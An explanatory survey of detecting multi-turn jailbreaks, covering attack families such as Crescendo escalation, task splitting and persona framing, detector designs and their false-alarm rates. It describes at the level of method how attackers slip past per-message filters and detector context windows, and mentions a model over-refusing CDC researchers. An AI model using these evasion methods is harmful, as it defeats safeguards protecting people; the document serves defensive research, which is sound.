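# Detecting multi-turn jailbreaks without false alarms on ordinary chat

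## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and what counts as a false alarm?

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to give help that its developers have trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several messages in one conversation. Many safety filters check one message at a time, so they can pass every message in a conversation that ends with the user getting harmful material. Detectors that check the whole conversation address this gap, but they also check all the service's harmless conversations. A false alarm occurs when a detector flags one of these harmless conversations.

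A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines to help. A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or the assistant, though some researchers count turns differently. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) counts every message as a turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) counts a user's message and the model's reply together as one turn, so an eight-turn session in its benchmark holds sixteen messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) drops the assistant's messages and scores only user turns.

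Many detectors have two main parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder is a neural network that turns text, either one turn or a whole conversation, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The classifier turns the vector into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the conversation looks more like an attack. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations.

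### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work the same way. Hu and colleagues sort attacks into eight strategies, while Cisco's security researchers use five. The two lists overlap heavily. Escalation, splitting, personas and similar framing, burying, and persistence together make up about 97% of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' training data.

Gradual escalation starts on a harmless subject and moves toward the harmful request in small steps. Each request relies on earlier turns for its meaning, so the last one can be short and vague and still draw a harmful answer. In Hu and colleagues' data, these conversations run from 6 to 34 turns, and it is hard to say at which turn the conversation became an attack. A quicker variant, with about twice as many examples in the same data, opens with a somewhat harmful request and makes each later one more specific.

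A user can split a request into a series of narrow questions, each with an acceptable answer, and put the answers together afterwards. Mishra and colleagues describe a privacy version, in which a model that would refuse to provide a person's profile may still give out the facts one at a time. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, read attackers' prompt logs and found that the attackers had split malicious tasks across several sessions. A detector that processes one conversation at a time would have only part of such a task as input.

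In persona set-up, the user first establishes a role or frame that makes the request look legitimate, such as a profession, a scholarly purpose or a piece of fiction. About half of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' training data, 24,392 of 48,339, use this kind of framing. Only 2,095 split a request into parts, so a detector trained on this data gets nearly twelve examples of framing for every example of splitting.

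An attacker can also bury one harmful turn late in a long, otherwise harmless conversation, or surround it with lengthy distractions. A less disguised method is to keep rephrasing a refused request, with a new pretext or an emotional appeal, until the model complies. Buried and persistent attacks often contain a turn that is clearly harmful by itself, so a filter that checks each message separately has a fair chance of catching them, but it may have no chance of catching careful escalation or splitting.

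The best-known gradual escalation attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They also automated the attack and tested it on part of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They found that the automated version did 29 to 61% better than other jailbreak methods against GPT-4, and 49 to 71% better against Gemini-Pro.

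Later that year, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences against experienced human attackers. On HarmBench, another set of harmful behaviours, each attacker had at most 30 minutes per attempt, and a human reviewer and then a GPT-4o classifier checked the claimed successes. The attackers' success rate was above 70% against defences for which automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates in the single digits. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues released the successes from all their experiments as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 2,912 user messages from 537 conversations, without the models' replies. Sheta and colleagues used MHJ to test a detector in 2026.

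Multi-turn attacks still work, but their success rate varies widely between models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco report on 6,986 such attacks against 15 closed models. The success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the same Grok model's rate was 43.47%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts but on 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. The three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. Across all 15 models, persona attacks succeeded most often (29.89%) and Crescendo-style escalation least often (20.04%).

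Those rates are per attack, and the average test conversation contained nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak could be quite different. Conley and Chang also chose many of the prompts for being hard to resist, and they tested models without the filters a finished product would have. Several of those models now have successors. The figures are good evidence that the attacks remain practical, but we can't infer much from them about how often real users succeed.

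### A failure that only the history reveals

Mishra and colleagues give a formal condition for the case that a message-by-message filter misses. They call it conversational risk accumulation. Take a session $S = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, where each $t_i$ is an exchange: a user's message and the model's reply. Let $y(S) = 1$ if the session as a whole violates the safety policy. Let $g(t_i)$ be a risk score for exchange $t_i$ alone, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{1\dots i-1})$ be a score that also uses everything before it. The per-turn threshold is $\tau$ and the session threshold is $\theta$. The session meets the condition if

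$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1\dots i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

A conversation is a multi-turn jailbreak if it is harmful, each exchange scores below the per-turn threshold when scored alone, and a score that uses the history reaches its own threshold.

The scores below are invented. They cover a five-exchange attack and a benign conversation on the same subject. The per-turn threshold is 0.50 and the session threshold is 0.60.

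| Exchange | Attack, each exchange alone | Attack, with history | Benign conversation, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

No single exchange in the attack scores above 0.30, so the per-turn filter doesn't flag it. With the history included, the attack's score reaches 0.71 at the fifth exchange, above the session threshold of 0.60. The benign conversation stays below 0.60 throughout. Lowering the session threshold to 0.45 catches the attack one exchange earlier but also flags the benign conversation at the fifth exchange.

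Whether a conversation meets the condition depends partly on the filter. A better per-turn score or a lower $\tau$ will catch some of these attacks at a single exchange, and those attacks then no longer qualify. The third part of the condition requires only that some history-based score reach $\theta$, so even a useless score that gave every conversation 1.0 would satisfy it. A history-based score is worth having only if it also stays below $\theta$ on harmless conversations. The definition does not require this, so it has to be measured separately.

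### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations at a threshold of 0.5. The rates they published correspond to these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Benign | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attack conversations that the detector flags. Here it is 5,391 of 5,856, or 92.1%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign conversations that the detector flags, which is 231 of 8,182, or 2.8%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither changes just because attacks become rarer, but the share of alarms that are correct falls.

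Both rates depend on the chosen threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign conversations score 0.6 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means benign conversations tend to score higher than attacks.

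Hu and colleagues' detector has an AUROC of 0.987 on the same test. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not guarantee few false alarms. If every attack scored 0.9 and every benign conversation 0.7, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every conversation.

### What the labels mean

These numbers also depend on what each dataset's makers counted as an attack. Some label any attempt as positive, and others label only the attempts that worked. MHJ contains only successful attacks. For *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) built 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, with human annotators playing the attacker. The annotators stopped when a dialogue was long enough, or when the model had clearly given in or firmly refused, so a positive label marks an attempt, whether or not it worked. Hu and colleagues label a dialogue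 in their training set as an attack only if some assistant turn contains harmful content. Their test set keeps each source's definition and draws partly on SafeDialBench, so the 5,856 attacks in the table may include some that failed.

Other researchers label conversations by the user's intent. One test in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) matches 600 attacks, averaging five user turns, with benign conversations on the same topics. No single turn in the attacks is harmful, and the user's aim separates them from the benign conversations. The test therefore isolates the ability to read a conversation as a whole much better than a set of attacks with openly harmful turns would.

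The choice of which conversations to label as jailbreaks can noticeably change a detector's score. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo on 200 harmful objectives and confirmed 149 successes. The other 51 runs crashed, leaving only the original blunt request in each. When the detector scored one user turn at a time, its AUROC was 0.50 (chance) on the confirmed successes and 0.59 on all 200 runs. The score was higher on the full set because the blunt requests were easy to spot, even though the detector could not distinguish the successful attacks from ordinary conversation. Sheta and colleagues left the crashed runs out of their main results.

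When conversations are labeled by whether the jailbreak succeeded, two with identical user turns can have opposite labels, because the same messages may succeed against one model and fail against another. A detector that reads only user turns cannot tell these conversations apart. Hu and colleagues' detector also reads the assistant's earlier replies, but it drops the final one before scoring, and that may be the reply in which the model complies. Detecting attempts rather than successes is arguably better anyway for a system that has to step in before harm occurs.

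Negative labels need the same care. Mishra and colleagues use a dataset called CoSafe as a stress test, and its negatives are direct, single-turn attacks. A detector that flags one has found a real attack, but the flag counts as a false alarm.

### False alarms and over-refusal

A false alarm is an error in the detector's output, while over-refusal occurs when the system refuses or blocks a legitimate request. A false alarm leads to over-refusal only if the system responds to the alarm by refusing. Mishra and colleagues propose milder responses: a warning, added friction, a log entry for later audit or a switch to a stricter policy. The default thresholds in their software trigger warnings instead of blocks.

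A chatbot can also refuse harmless requests without a detector, because its training leads it to decline them. Counting its refusals therefore doesn't measure a detector's false alarms. Mistaken refusals can have serious consequences. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

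### Three kinds of benign conversation

Questions like those of the CDC researchers are sensitive but legitimate: the subject overlaps with that of real attacks, and the purpose is sound. Hu and colleagues include conversations of this kind among their benign examples. Most of what people type into a chatbot is much further from any attack. Ordinary chat is everyday open-domain conversation with no harmful aim, and researchers mostly take it from a few public collections:

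- WildChat is a log of real conversations between users and chatbots. It contains some genuine jailbreaks, as Sheta and colleagues point out, so an alarm on a WildChat conversation can be correct even where a test counts it as false.
- ShareGPT is a community collection of chatbot conversations that users chose to share.
- UltraChat is a large set of multi-turn dialogues. Hu and colleagues list it among real-world sources, but language models wrote both sides of its conversations, which makes it weaker evidence about what people actually type.

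Hard negatives are benign conversations that resemble attacks in topic or structure. Researchers often build them on purpose, since natural conversations are seldom structured like jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues generated benign conversations that grow steadily more complex, change topic or run long. A benign twin is a hard negative that matches one particular attack. Mishra and colleagues released 600 attacks and 600 twins with matching topics, all eight user turns long, so that a detector should not be able to tell them apart by length or topic. Hard negatives overlap with sensitive questions, because a nurse's questions about overdoses resemble an attack in topic whether or not a researcher designed them to.

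The mix matters because very different detectors can have the same overall false-alarm rate. Suppose a benign test set holds 900 ordinary chats and 100 hard negatives, and a detector flags 30 conversations, for an overall rate of 3%. If all 30 are hard negatives, the detector flags 30% of the hard negatives and no ordinary chats. If all 30 are ordinary chats, it flags one ordinary chat in thirty and no hard negatives. Hu and colleagues' 2.8% is also an overall rate, pooled across conversations from five public collections and a batch of synthetic hard negatives.

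## How does an encoder classify a whole conversation?

The evidence of a multi-turn jailbreak often lies in how the turns relate, so a detector needs to combine information from different turns. Five designs differ in where they combine it.

| Design | What the encoder processes | How turns combine | Does turn order affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of turn scores | One turn at a time | The highest score counts | No |
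| Joined text | All turns as one text | Inside the encoder | Yes |
| Averaged turn vectors | One turn at a time | Mean of the vectors | No |
| Two-level encoder | One turn at a time | A second network relates the turn vectors | Yes |
| Recurrent network | One turn, or a few numbers describing it | A running state changes with each turn | Yes |

### Scoring each turn and taking the maximum

The simplest design reuses a filter built for single messages. The filter gives each turn $t$ a score $p_t$, and the conversation gets the highest one:

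$$p(C) = \max(p_1, \dots, p_T).$$

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes the usual version, which applies a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 to every turn. The maximum is the right choice if a set is positive whenever at least one of its members is positive. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on grading the steps of a model's reasoning, calls this the standard multi-instance assumption. A harmful request buried in small talk fits the assumption, but one split into questions that are each acceptable on their own does not.

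False alarms also build up with length, because each turn gives the filter another chance to be wrong. Suppose it flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. It would then flag $1 - 0.99^8 = 7.7\%$ of harmless eight-turn conversations and 21.4% of harmless 24-turn ones. Errors within one conversation probably cluster, which would make the real increase smaller.

Qiu and Li (2026) report a severe case of this in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. Their detector groups the vectors of known harmful and harmless examples into clusters, then scores a new input by whether it lies closer to a harmful or a harmless cluster centre. They tested it on 896 examples from a dataset of word-substitution cipher attacks, using a threshold they had chosen on complete prompts. The detector flagged 11.0% of the harmless examples when each arrived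 as one complete prompt, but 51.2% when they scored the user turns one by one and raised an alarm if any turn crossed the threshold. The false-positive rate of a conventional classifier on the same encoder rose from 10.7% to 100%.

Compounding is probably only part of the explanation. A fragment of a cipher instruction looks quite different from the complete prompts used to set the threshold, and nearly half of the benign examples contain harmful or toxic vocabulary by design. The rates in this test are therefore not the ones to expect on ordinary chat. Context can still help. When Qiu and Li gave the encoder all user turns so far instead of the latest one in the same test, false alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and detection rose from 93.7% to 95.8%.

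Sheta and colleagues got the opposite result. They scored sliding windows of user turns and took the highest score. The score measures how closely the target model's gradient, the direction its parameters would move to make compliance more likely, matches the gradient for known unsafe prompts. Single-turn windows were best at separating human-written attacks from benign WildChat conversations, and longer windows did steadily worse. With longer windows, successful Crescendo attacks ranked below ordinary conversations. On a second target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the order reversed and the full history did best, though separation was close to chance at every length.

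Training may explain the disagreement. Qiu and Li's encoder was trained on complete prompts, which resemble an accumulated history. The gradient score was designed for single prompts, and nobody had adjusted it for longer input. If so, adding context to an existing single-message score is risky, and a multi-turn detector should be trained on whole conversations.

### Joining all turns into one text

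The most direct way to classify a whole conversation is to join the turns in order and encode them as a single text. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) uses this design in its detector for harmful chat dialogue, where one pretrained encoder processes the turns chronologically and produces one vector for the dialogue. The encoder therefore processes a vague final request, such as "now do the second part", together with the earlier turns that give it meaning.

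The mechanism that connects them is attention. Most current encoders are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and update each token's vector using the others. For token $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, and for every token $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all vectors of length $d$. The update is a weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

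In each layer, an encoder computes a weight for each token's attention to every token, so a text of $N$ tokens requires $N^2$ weights. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and requires $6{,}144^2 = 37{,}748{,}736$ weights per layer.

Many encoders avoid that problem by accepting only short inputs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 127,465 conversation-level examples with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The average conversation in Hu and colleagues' test set has about 1,962 tokens, so a detector with that limit would lose nearly half of it.

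A classifier reading joined text can also miss the harmful part when most of the text is harmless. *LongGuard* (2026) reports an experiment on 15 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler grew around an unsafe passage, the share of unsafe inputs they caught fell by more than 50% on average. With conversational filler, the rate for six of the models together fell from 68.7% at about 250 tokens to 27.3% at about 32,000. The drop came more from the unsafe passage's shrinking share of the text than from the text's length.

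*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this effect on 1,010 conversations. It compares the F1 scores of four language models given either the full transcript or only the last five turns (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct). Llama Guard 4's score rose from 0.42 on full transcripts to 0.51 on the last five turns, and GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The other two models gained little or nothing from the shorter input. Cutting the history isn't a reliable fix, though, because an attacker can spread a request over more turns than are kept.

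### Averaging turn vectors

A cheaper option is to encode the turns separately and average their vectors $s_1, \dots, s_T$ before classifying. If the classifier is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the conversation's raw score is just the average of the raw scores the turns would get alone:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot s_t + b).$$

Averaging the scores of individual turns never gives a conversation a higher score than its most suspicious turn. The order of the turns doesn't affect the average either, so a conversation that gradually escalates gets the same score as one with the same turns in reverse. And if only one of 20 turns is harmful, its score has a weight of just one twentieth.

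*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) makes the same point about a weighted average that gives later turns more weight. If every turn scores 0.5, the weighted average stays at 0.5 however long the user persists. Corll's replacement starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns with any suspicious pattern, plus smaller bonuses for variety and escalation. Four turns at 0.5 then score $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ before any bonuses, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7.

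At that threshold, this rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all from WildChat. But Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences that fit the detector's pattern categories. The rule caught none of a separate set of Crescendo-style attacks, because their wording is innocuous and the individual turns gave it no scores to add up.

Another refinement is attention pooling, which learns how much each turn should count. In the form given in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a small network $\omega$ rates each vector, and the ratings become weights:

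$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\omega(s_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\omega(s_j))}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i s_i.$$

Weighted pooling reduces the dilution because it can put most of the weight on one turn. With a linear classifier, though, the conversation's score is still a weighted average of the turns' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. To recognise a request split into harmless parts, the detector has to adjust each turn's vector based on the other turns before pooling them.

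### The two-level encoder, step by step

Hu and colleagues' detector does this with two networks: one processes each turn alone, and a smaller one relates the results.

The first network is Multilingual E5-base, a pretrained text encoder with 12 layers and 278 million parameters. It encodes each turn separately, with a marker for the speaker (user or assistant), and drops anything beyond 256 tokens. For each turn, it produces a summary vector $s_t$ of 768 numbers and a matrix $H_t$ with one 768-number vector per token.

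The second network starts from the sequence $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The extra vector $s_0$ belongs to no turn; the network learns it during training and uses it to collect information about the conversation as a whole. Attention alone would treat these vectors as an unordered set, so the network adds two more learned vectors to each one:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + p_i + e_{\rho_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ encodes the position, and $e_{\rho_i}$ encodes the role: user, assistant, or the extra vector.

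Each of the second network's four layers then applies two kinds of attention. Unlike averaging, self-attention updates every vector using all the others, both earlier and later. The vector for a short request at turn 9 can pick up information from turn 3, and the vector for turn 3 can change based on later turns.

A single summary vector may lose a telling phrase from a long message, so the network also keeps all the token vectors in one stack, $M = [H_1; \dots; H_T]$. Cross-attention lets each turn vector, and the conversation vector, draw on any token in the conversation. Its queries come from the turn vectors, and its keys and values come from $M$.

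After the last layer, a learned query weights the turns by importance, and the network adds their weighted sum to the conversation vector. The result, $z$, goes through a linear classifier with two outputs, which a softmax converts into a probability $p(C)$ that the conversation is a jailbreak. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L} = -y \log p(C) - (1-y)\log(1 - p(C)),$$

where $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign conversation. There is one label per conversation, so nothing in the training data marks the turn at which an attack began.

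Hu and colleagues trained the detector in two stages. They first froze the turn encoder and trained only the second network for two epochs (passes through the data), at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. They then trained both for four more epochs, with a lower rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the turn encoder. Freezing a pretrained encoder at first is a common precaution, because a new network's early errors can damage what the encoder has already learned.

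### What the two-level design saves

Encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens separately takes $24 \times 256^2 = 1{,}572{,}864$ attention weights per layer, one twenty-fourth of the 37.7 million needed to encode them as one joined text. Each layer of the second network adds $25 \times 25 = 625$ weights for self-attention and $25 \times 6{,}144 = 153{,}600$ for cross-attention.

The total saving is much smaller than 24-fold because a transformer also processes every token individually in each layer, and that work is the same in both designs. By a rough count, the saving for an encoder of this width is a little over half of all the arithmetic for the full 24 turns, and less for shorter conversations. A live service could save more by storing the outputs for earlier turns, since they don't change when a new message arrives.

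The design keeps only the latest 24 turns, but Hu and colleagues' test conversations run to as many as 102. An attacker could set up a persona early and then chat until those turns dropped out of the detector's input.

### Data and results

The training set has 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. To keep the 14,038 test conversations separate, Hu and colleagues removed any that matched a training conversation in full, shared its first or last two turns, or had the same first or last user message.

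They compared the detector with Llama 3.3 70B and three Claude models. One Llama version received only the last four turns. Two others examined the full conversation from three angles: the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. One of these raised an alarm if any of the three answers was positive, and the other required at least two.

| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
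|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, two of three answers | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three answers | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Two-level encoder, threshold 0.5 | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The encoder caught more attacks than Claude Opus 4.7 with half the false alarms. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7, so this result doesn't show how the encoder compares with the best general-purpose models now. The comparison was also uneven because the encoder had trained on nearly 100,000 examples prepared for this exact task, while the other models were general-purpose.

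The comparison is also weak evidence about joined text, because the four-turn Llama version, which Hu and colleagues call "Concatenation", is a different model and leaves out most of a long conversation. A fair test would train a long-context encoder on the same 98,626 conversations with their turns joined, but they did not run one.

Hu and colleagues describe the test as out-of-distribution, meaning that its data differ in kind from the training data. That is hard to accept for the benign half. UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 (a collection of crowd-sourced assistant dialogues) supplied both the open-domain part of the training set and 6,665 of the 8,182 benign test conversations, or 81%. Even with duplicates removed, these test conversations share the topics, style and quirks of each collection with the training data.

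The training and test attacks also overlap in kind, since both sets include personas, escalation, split requests, sudden insertions and instruction overrides. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks synthetically. The clearest new type in the test set is the cipher attack, with 111 examples, which is not on their list of training strategies. They report no separate detection rate for cipher attacks. They also ran no leave-one-family-out test, which would train the detector on all attack families but one and test it on the one left out. The 92.1% is therefore a detection rate for familiar kinds of attack.

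The counts also limit how far the false-alarm rate for each group of conversations can differ from the pooled rate of 2.8%. If all 231 false alarms came from the four open-domain collections, the rate there would be 3.5%. If they all came from the other 1,517 conversations, which are mostly hard negatives and sensitive topics, the rate would be 15.2% there and zero in the open-domain collections.

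### Which parts of the detector matter

To find out what each part contributes, Hu and colleagues trained versions without it and tested them at the same threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.82% | 0.987 |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.08% | 0.980 |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 2.96% | 0.967 |
| Averaged turn vectors | 75.6% | 4.62% | 0.960 |

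Averaging missed 24.4% of attacks, compared with 7.9% for the full detector, and raised more false alarms. All four versions use the same turn encoder, so this is good evidence that relating the turns to each other improves detection.

Self-attention alone caught nearly as many attacks as the full detector but flagged 185 more benign conversations. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its responding to the structure of an escalation, which benign instructional conversations share. For example, a user learning to program also asks for something more specific at every turn. Cross-attention gives the network access to the words, which can show that the subject is harmless. This explanation fits the numbers, but Hu and colleagues did not publish which conversations the self-attention version got wrong. Raising that version's threshold would remove some of the false alarms but lower its detection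 rate further.

Small differences between versions of the detector may not mean much, because results also vary with the number of layers in the second network. With one to five layers, false alarms ranged from 2.55% to 2.98% and detection from 89.8% to 92.1%, with no steady trend. The 1.3-point gap in detection between the full detector and self-attention alone is within that spread, but the gap in false alarms is about five times the spread. Four layers detected the most attacks, but Hu and colleagues made this comparison on the test set. If they also used that set to choose the number of layers, the headline figures slightly overstate the detector's performance.

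Hu and colleagues also measured which turns the conversation vector attended to in 500 attacks and 500 benign conversations. In benign conversations, about 40% of the self-attention went to the first three turns, while in attacks it was spread across the conversation. Cross-attention at turn 21 was 16 times as strong in attacks as in benign conversations. They interpret this as a sign that the encoder learned to detect escalation. The difference could also arise if the attacks in the sample were longer, because a short conversation has no turn 21 to attend to.

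### A recurrent network over turn vectors

A recurrent network processes turns in order and keeps a state, a vector that it updates at each turn. It never goes back to earlier text, so the cost of combining turns stays the same however long the conversation gets. DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built, uses BERT, an older and widely used text encoder, to turn each user message into a vector $e_t$. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then updates the state $h_t$:

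$$u_t = \sigma(A_u e_t + B_u h_{t-1} + b_u), \qquad r_t = \sigma(A_r e_t + B_r h_{t-1} + b_r),$$

$$n_t = \tanh(A e_t + B(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b), \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t \odot (n_t - h_{t-1}).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the constants $b$. The network computes a proposed state $n_t$, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters it. The update gate $u_t$ then sets how far each entry moves from its old value toward the proposed one. If an entry is 0.6, its proposed value is 1.0 and its update gate is 0.25, the new entry is $0.6 + 0.25 \times (1.0 - 0.6) = 0.7$. Small signs of risk can accumulate this way over many turns.

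They can also fade, and the state can smooth out a blatant request. DeepContext therefore gives its classifier both the state and the latest turn's vector.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 sequences, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, so it raised false alarms on about 3.5% of the benign conversations. The paper does not give the alarm threshold. Only a quarter of the benign conversations are general chat; the rest are function calling, instruction following and helpful-assistant dialogue. DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84, and the best of nine other systems had 0.67. The test did not include a version without the recurrent layer, so it can't separate the benefit of the design from that of the training data.

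### CRA-Net: a recurrent network that receives no text

Mishra and colleagues went further and removed the text. Their network, CRA-Net, receives only eight numbers for each exchange between user and model. Three of them are designed to track the conversation's course.

Topic drift compares the user's initial purpose with the current state of the conversation. A small sentence encoder turns the first into a vector $\mathbf{e}_0$ and a summary of the conversation at exchange $t$ into $\mathbf{e}_t$. The signal depends on the angle $\varphi_t$ between them:

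$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos \varphi_t.$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Harmless conversations also drift from topic to topic, so drift alone is weak evidence of a jailbreak.

Accumulated disclosure tracks how complete a profile the model has given out of each person, organisation or place. For a person, the list of attributes might be name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a sensitivity weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. For entity $k$, let $w_k$ be the total weight disclosed so far, $w_k^{\max}$ the most that could be disclosed, and $a_k$ the fraction of attributes disclosed. Then

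$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}.$$

Squaring $a_k$ makes the last few facts count far more than the first few. Suppose a person's name, employer and role have weight 0.05 each, location and schedule 0.20 each, and contact details 0.35, for a maximum of 0.90. After the first three facts, $S_2 = 0.15 \times 0.5^2 / 0.90 = 0.04$. After five facts, it is 0.42, and after all six it is 1.

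Declining refusal is meant to catch a model that gives way under pressure. Let $c_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 otherwise. The signal is the negative slope of a straight line fitted to the recent values:

$$S_3(t) = -\,\text{slope}(c_{t-w}, \dots, c_t),$$

where $w$ is 6 by default. Mishra and colleagues' text at one point assigns 1 to compliance, but the formula has the intended sign only if 1 means refusal. For four replies coded 1, 1, 0, 0, the slope is $-0.4$ and the signal is 0.4. A model that complies from the start produces a flat line and a signal of 0, so an attack that never meets resistance leaves no trace here.

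A keyword list determines what counts as a refusal. Mishra and colleagues compared its output with labels from the guard model Llama Guard 3 on 200 excerpts, and the two agreed on only 11.5%. Llama Guard labels unsafe content, not refusals, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the list identifies refusals accurately.

CRA-Net rescales $S_1$ and $S_3$ to between 0 and 1. The other five inputs are the length of the reply, the exchange's position in the conversation, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and a risk score from any existing message-level filter. Two conversations with the same eight numbers at each exchange get the same score, even if their subjects differ.

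A GRU with a state $g_t$ of 128 numbers takes the eight inputs, $x_t$, and gives a risk score $\hat{p}_t$ after every exchange, using learned weights $a$ and a learned constant $b$:

$$g_t = \text{GRU}(x_t, g_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{p}_t = \sigma(a \cdot g_t + b).$$

Mishra and colleagues describe a network with two layers and about 52,000 parameters, but that count fits a single layer. Two layers would need about 152,000. Either way, the network is far smaller than a text encoder.

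Training uses one label $y$ for the whole session and applies it to every exchange. That creates a problem, because the opening of an attack may be harmless and still carry the label "attack". The loss therefore gives later exchanges more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big(\frac{t}{n}\Big)^{\rho} \Big[\,y \log \hat{p}_t + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p}_t)\Big].$$

With the default $\rho = 1$ and eight exchanges, the first exchange has a weight of 1/8 and the last has a weight of 1. A further term discourages the network from using session length as a shortcut. A later variant adds family-adversarial training, which discourages the network from encoding the attack family.

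Mishra and colleagues tested several ways of combining the signals on 240 sessions from their own benchmark, half of them benign twins. They set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a separate validation set.

| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate on benign twins |
|---|---|---|
| Highest topic drift at any exchange | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Fixed weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Simple network on each input's highest value | 0.787 | 60.8% |
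| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |

The gap between the last two rows, which use similar inputs, shrank when Mishra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the benchmark's template sentences. CRA-Net fell to 0.829, barely ahead of the simple network at 0.799, which weakens the evidence for following the signals over time. At a threshold set on the paraphrased version, CRA-Net flagged 20% of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations.

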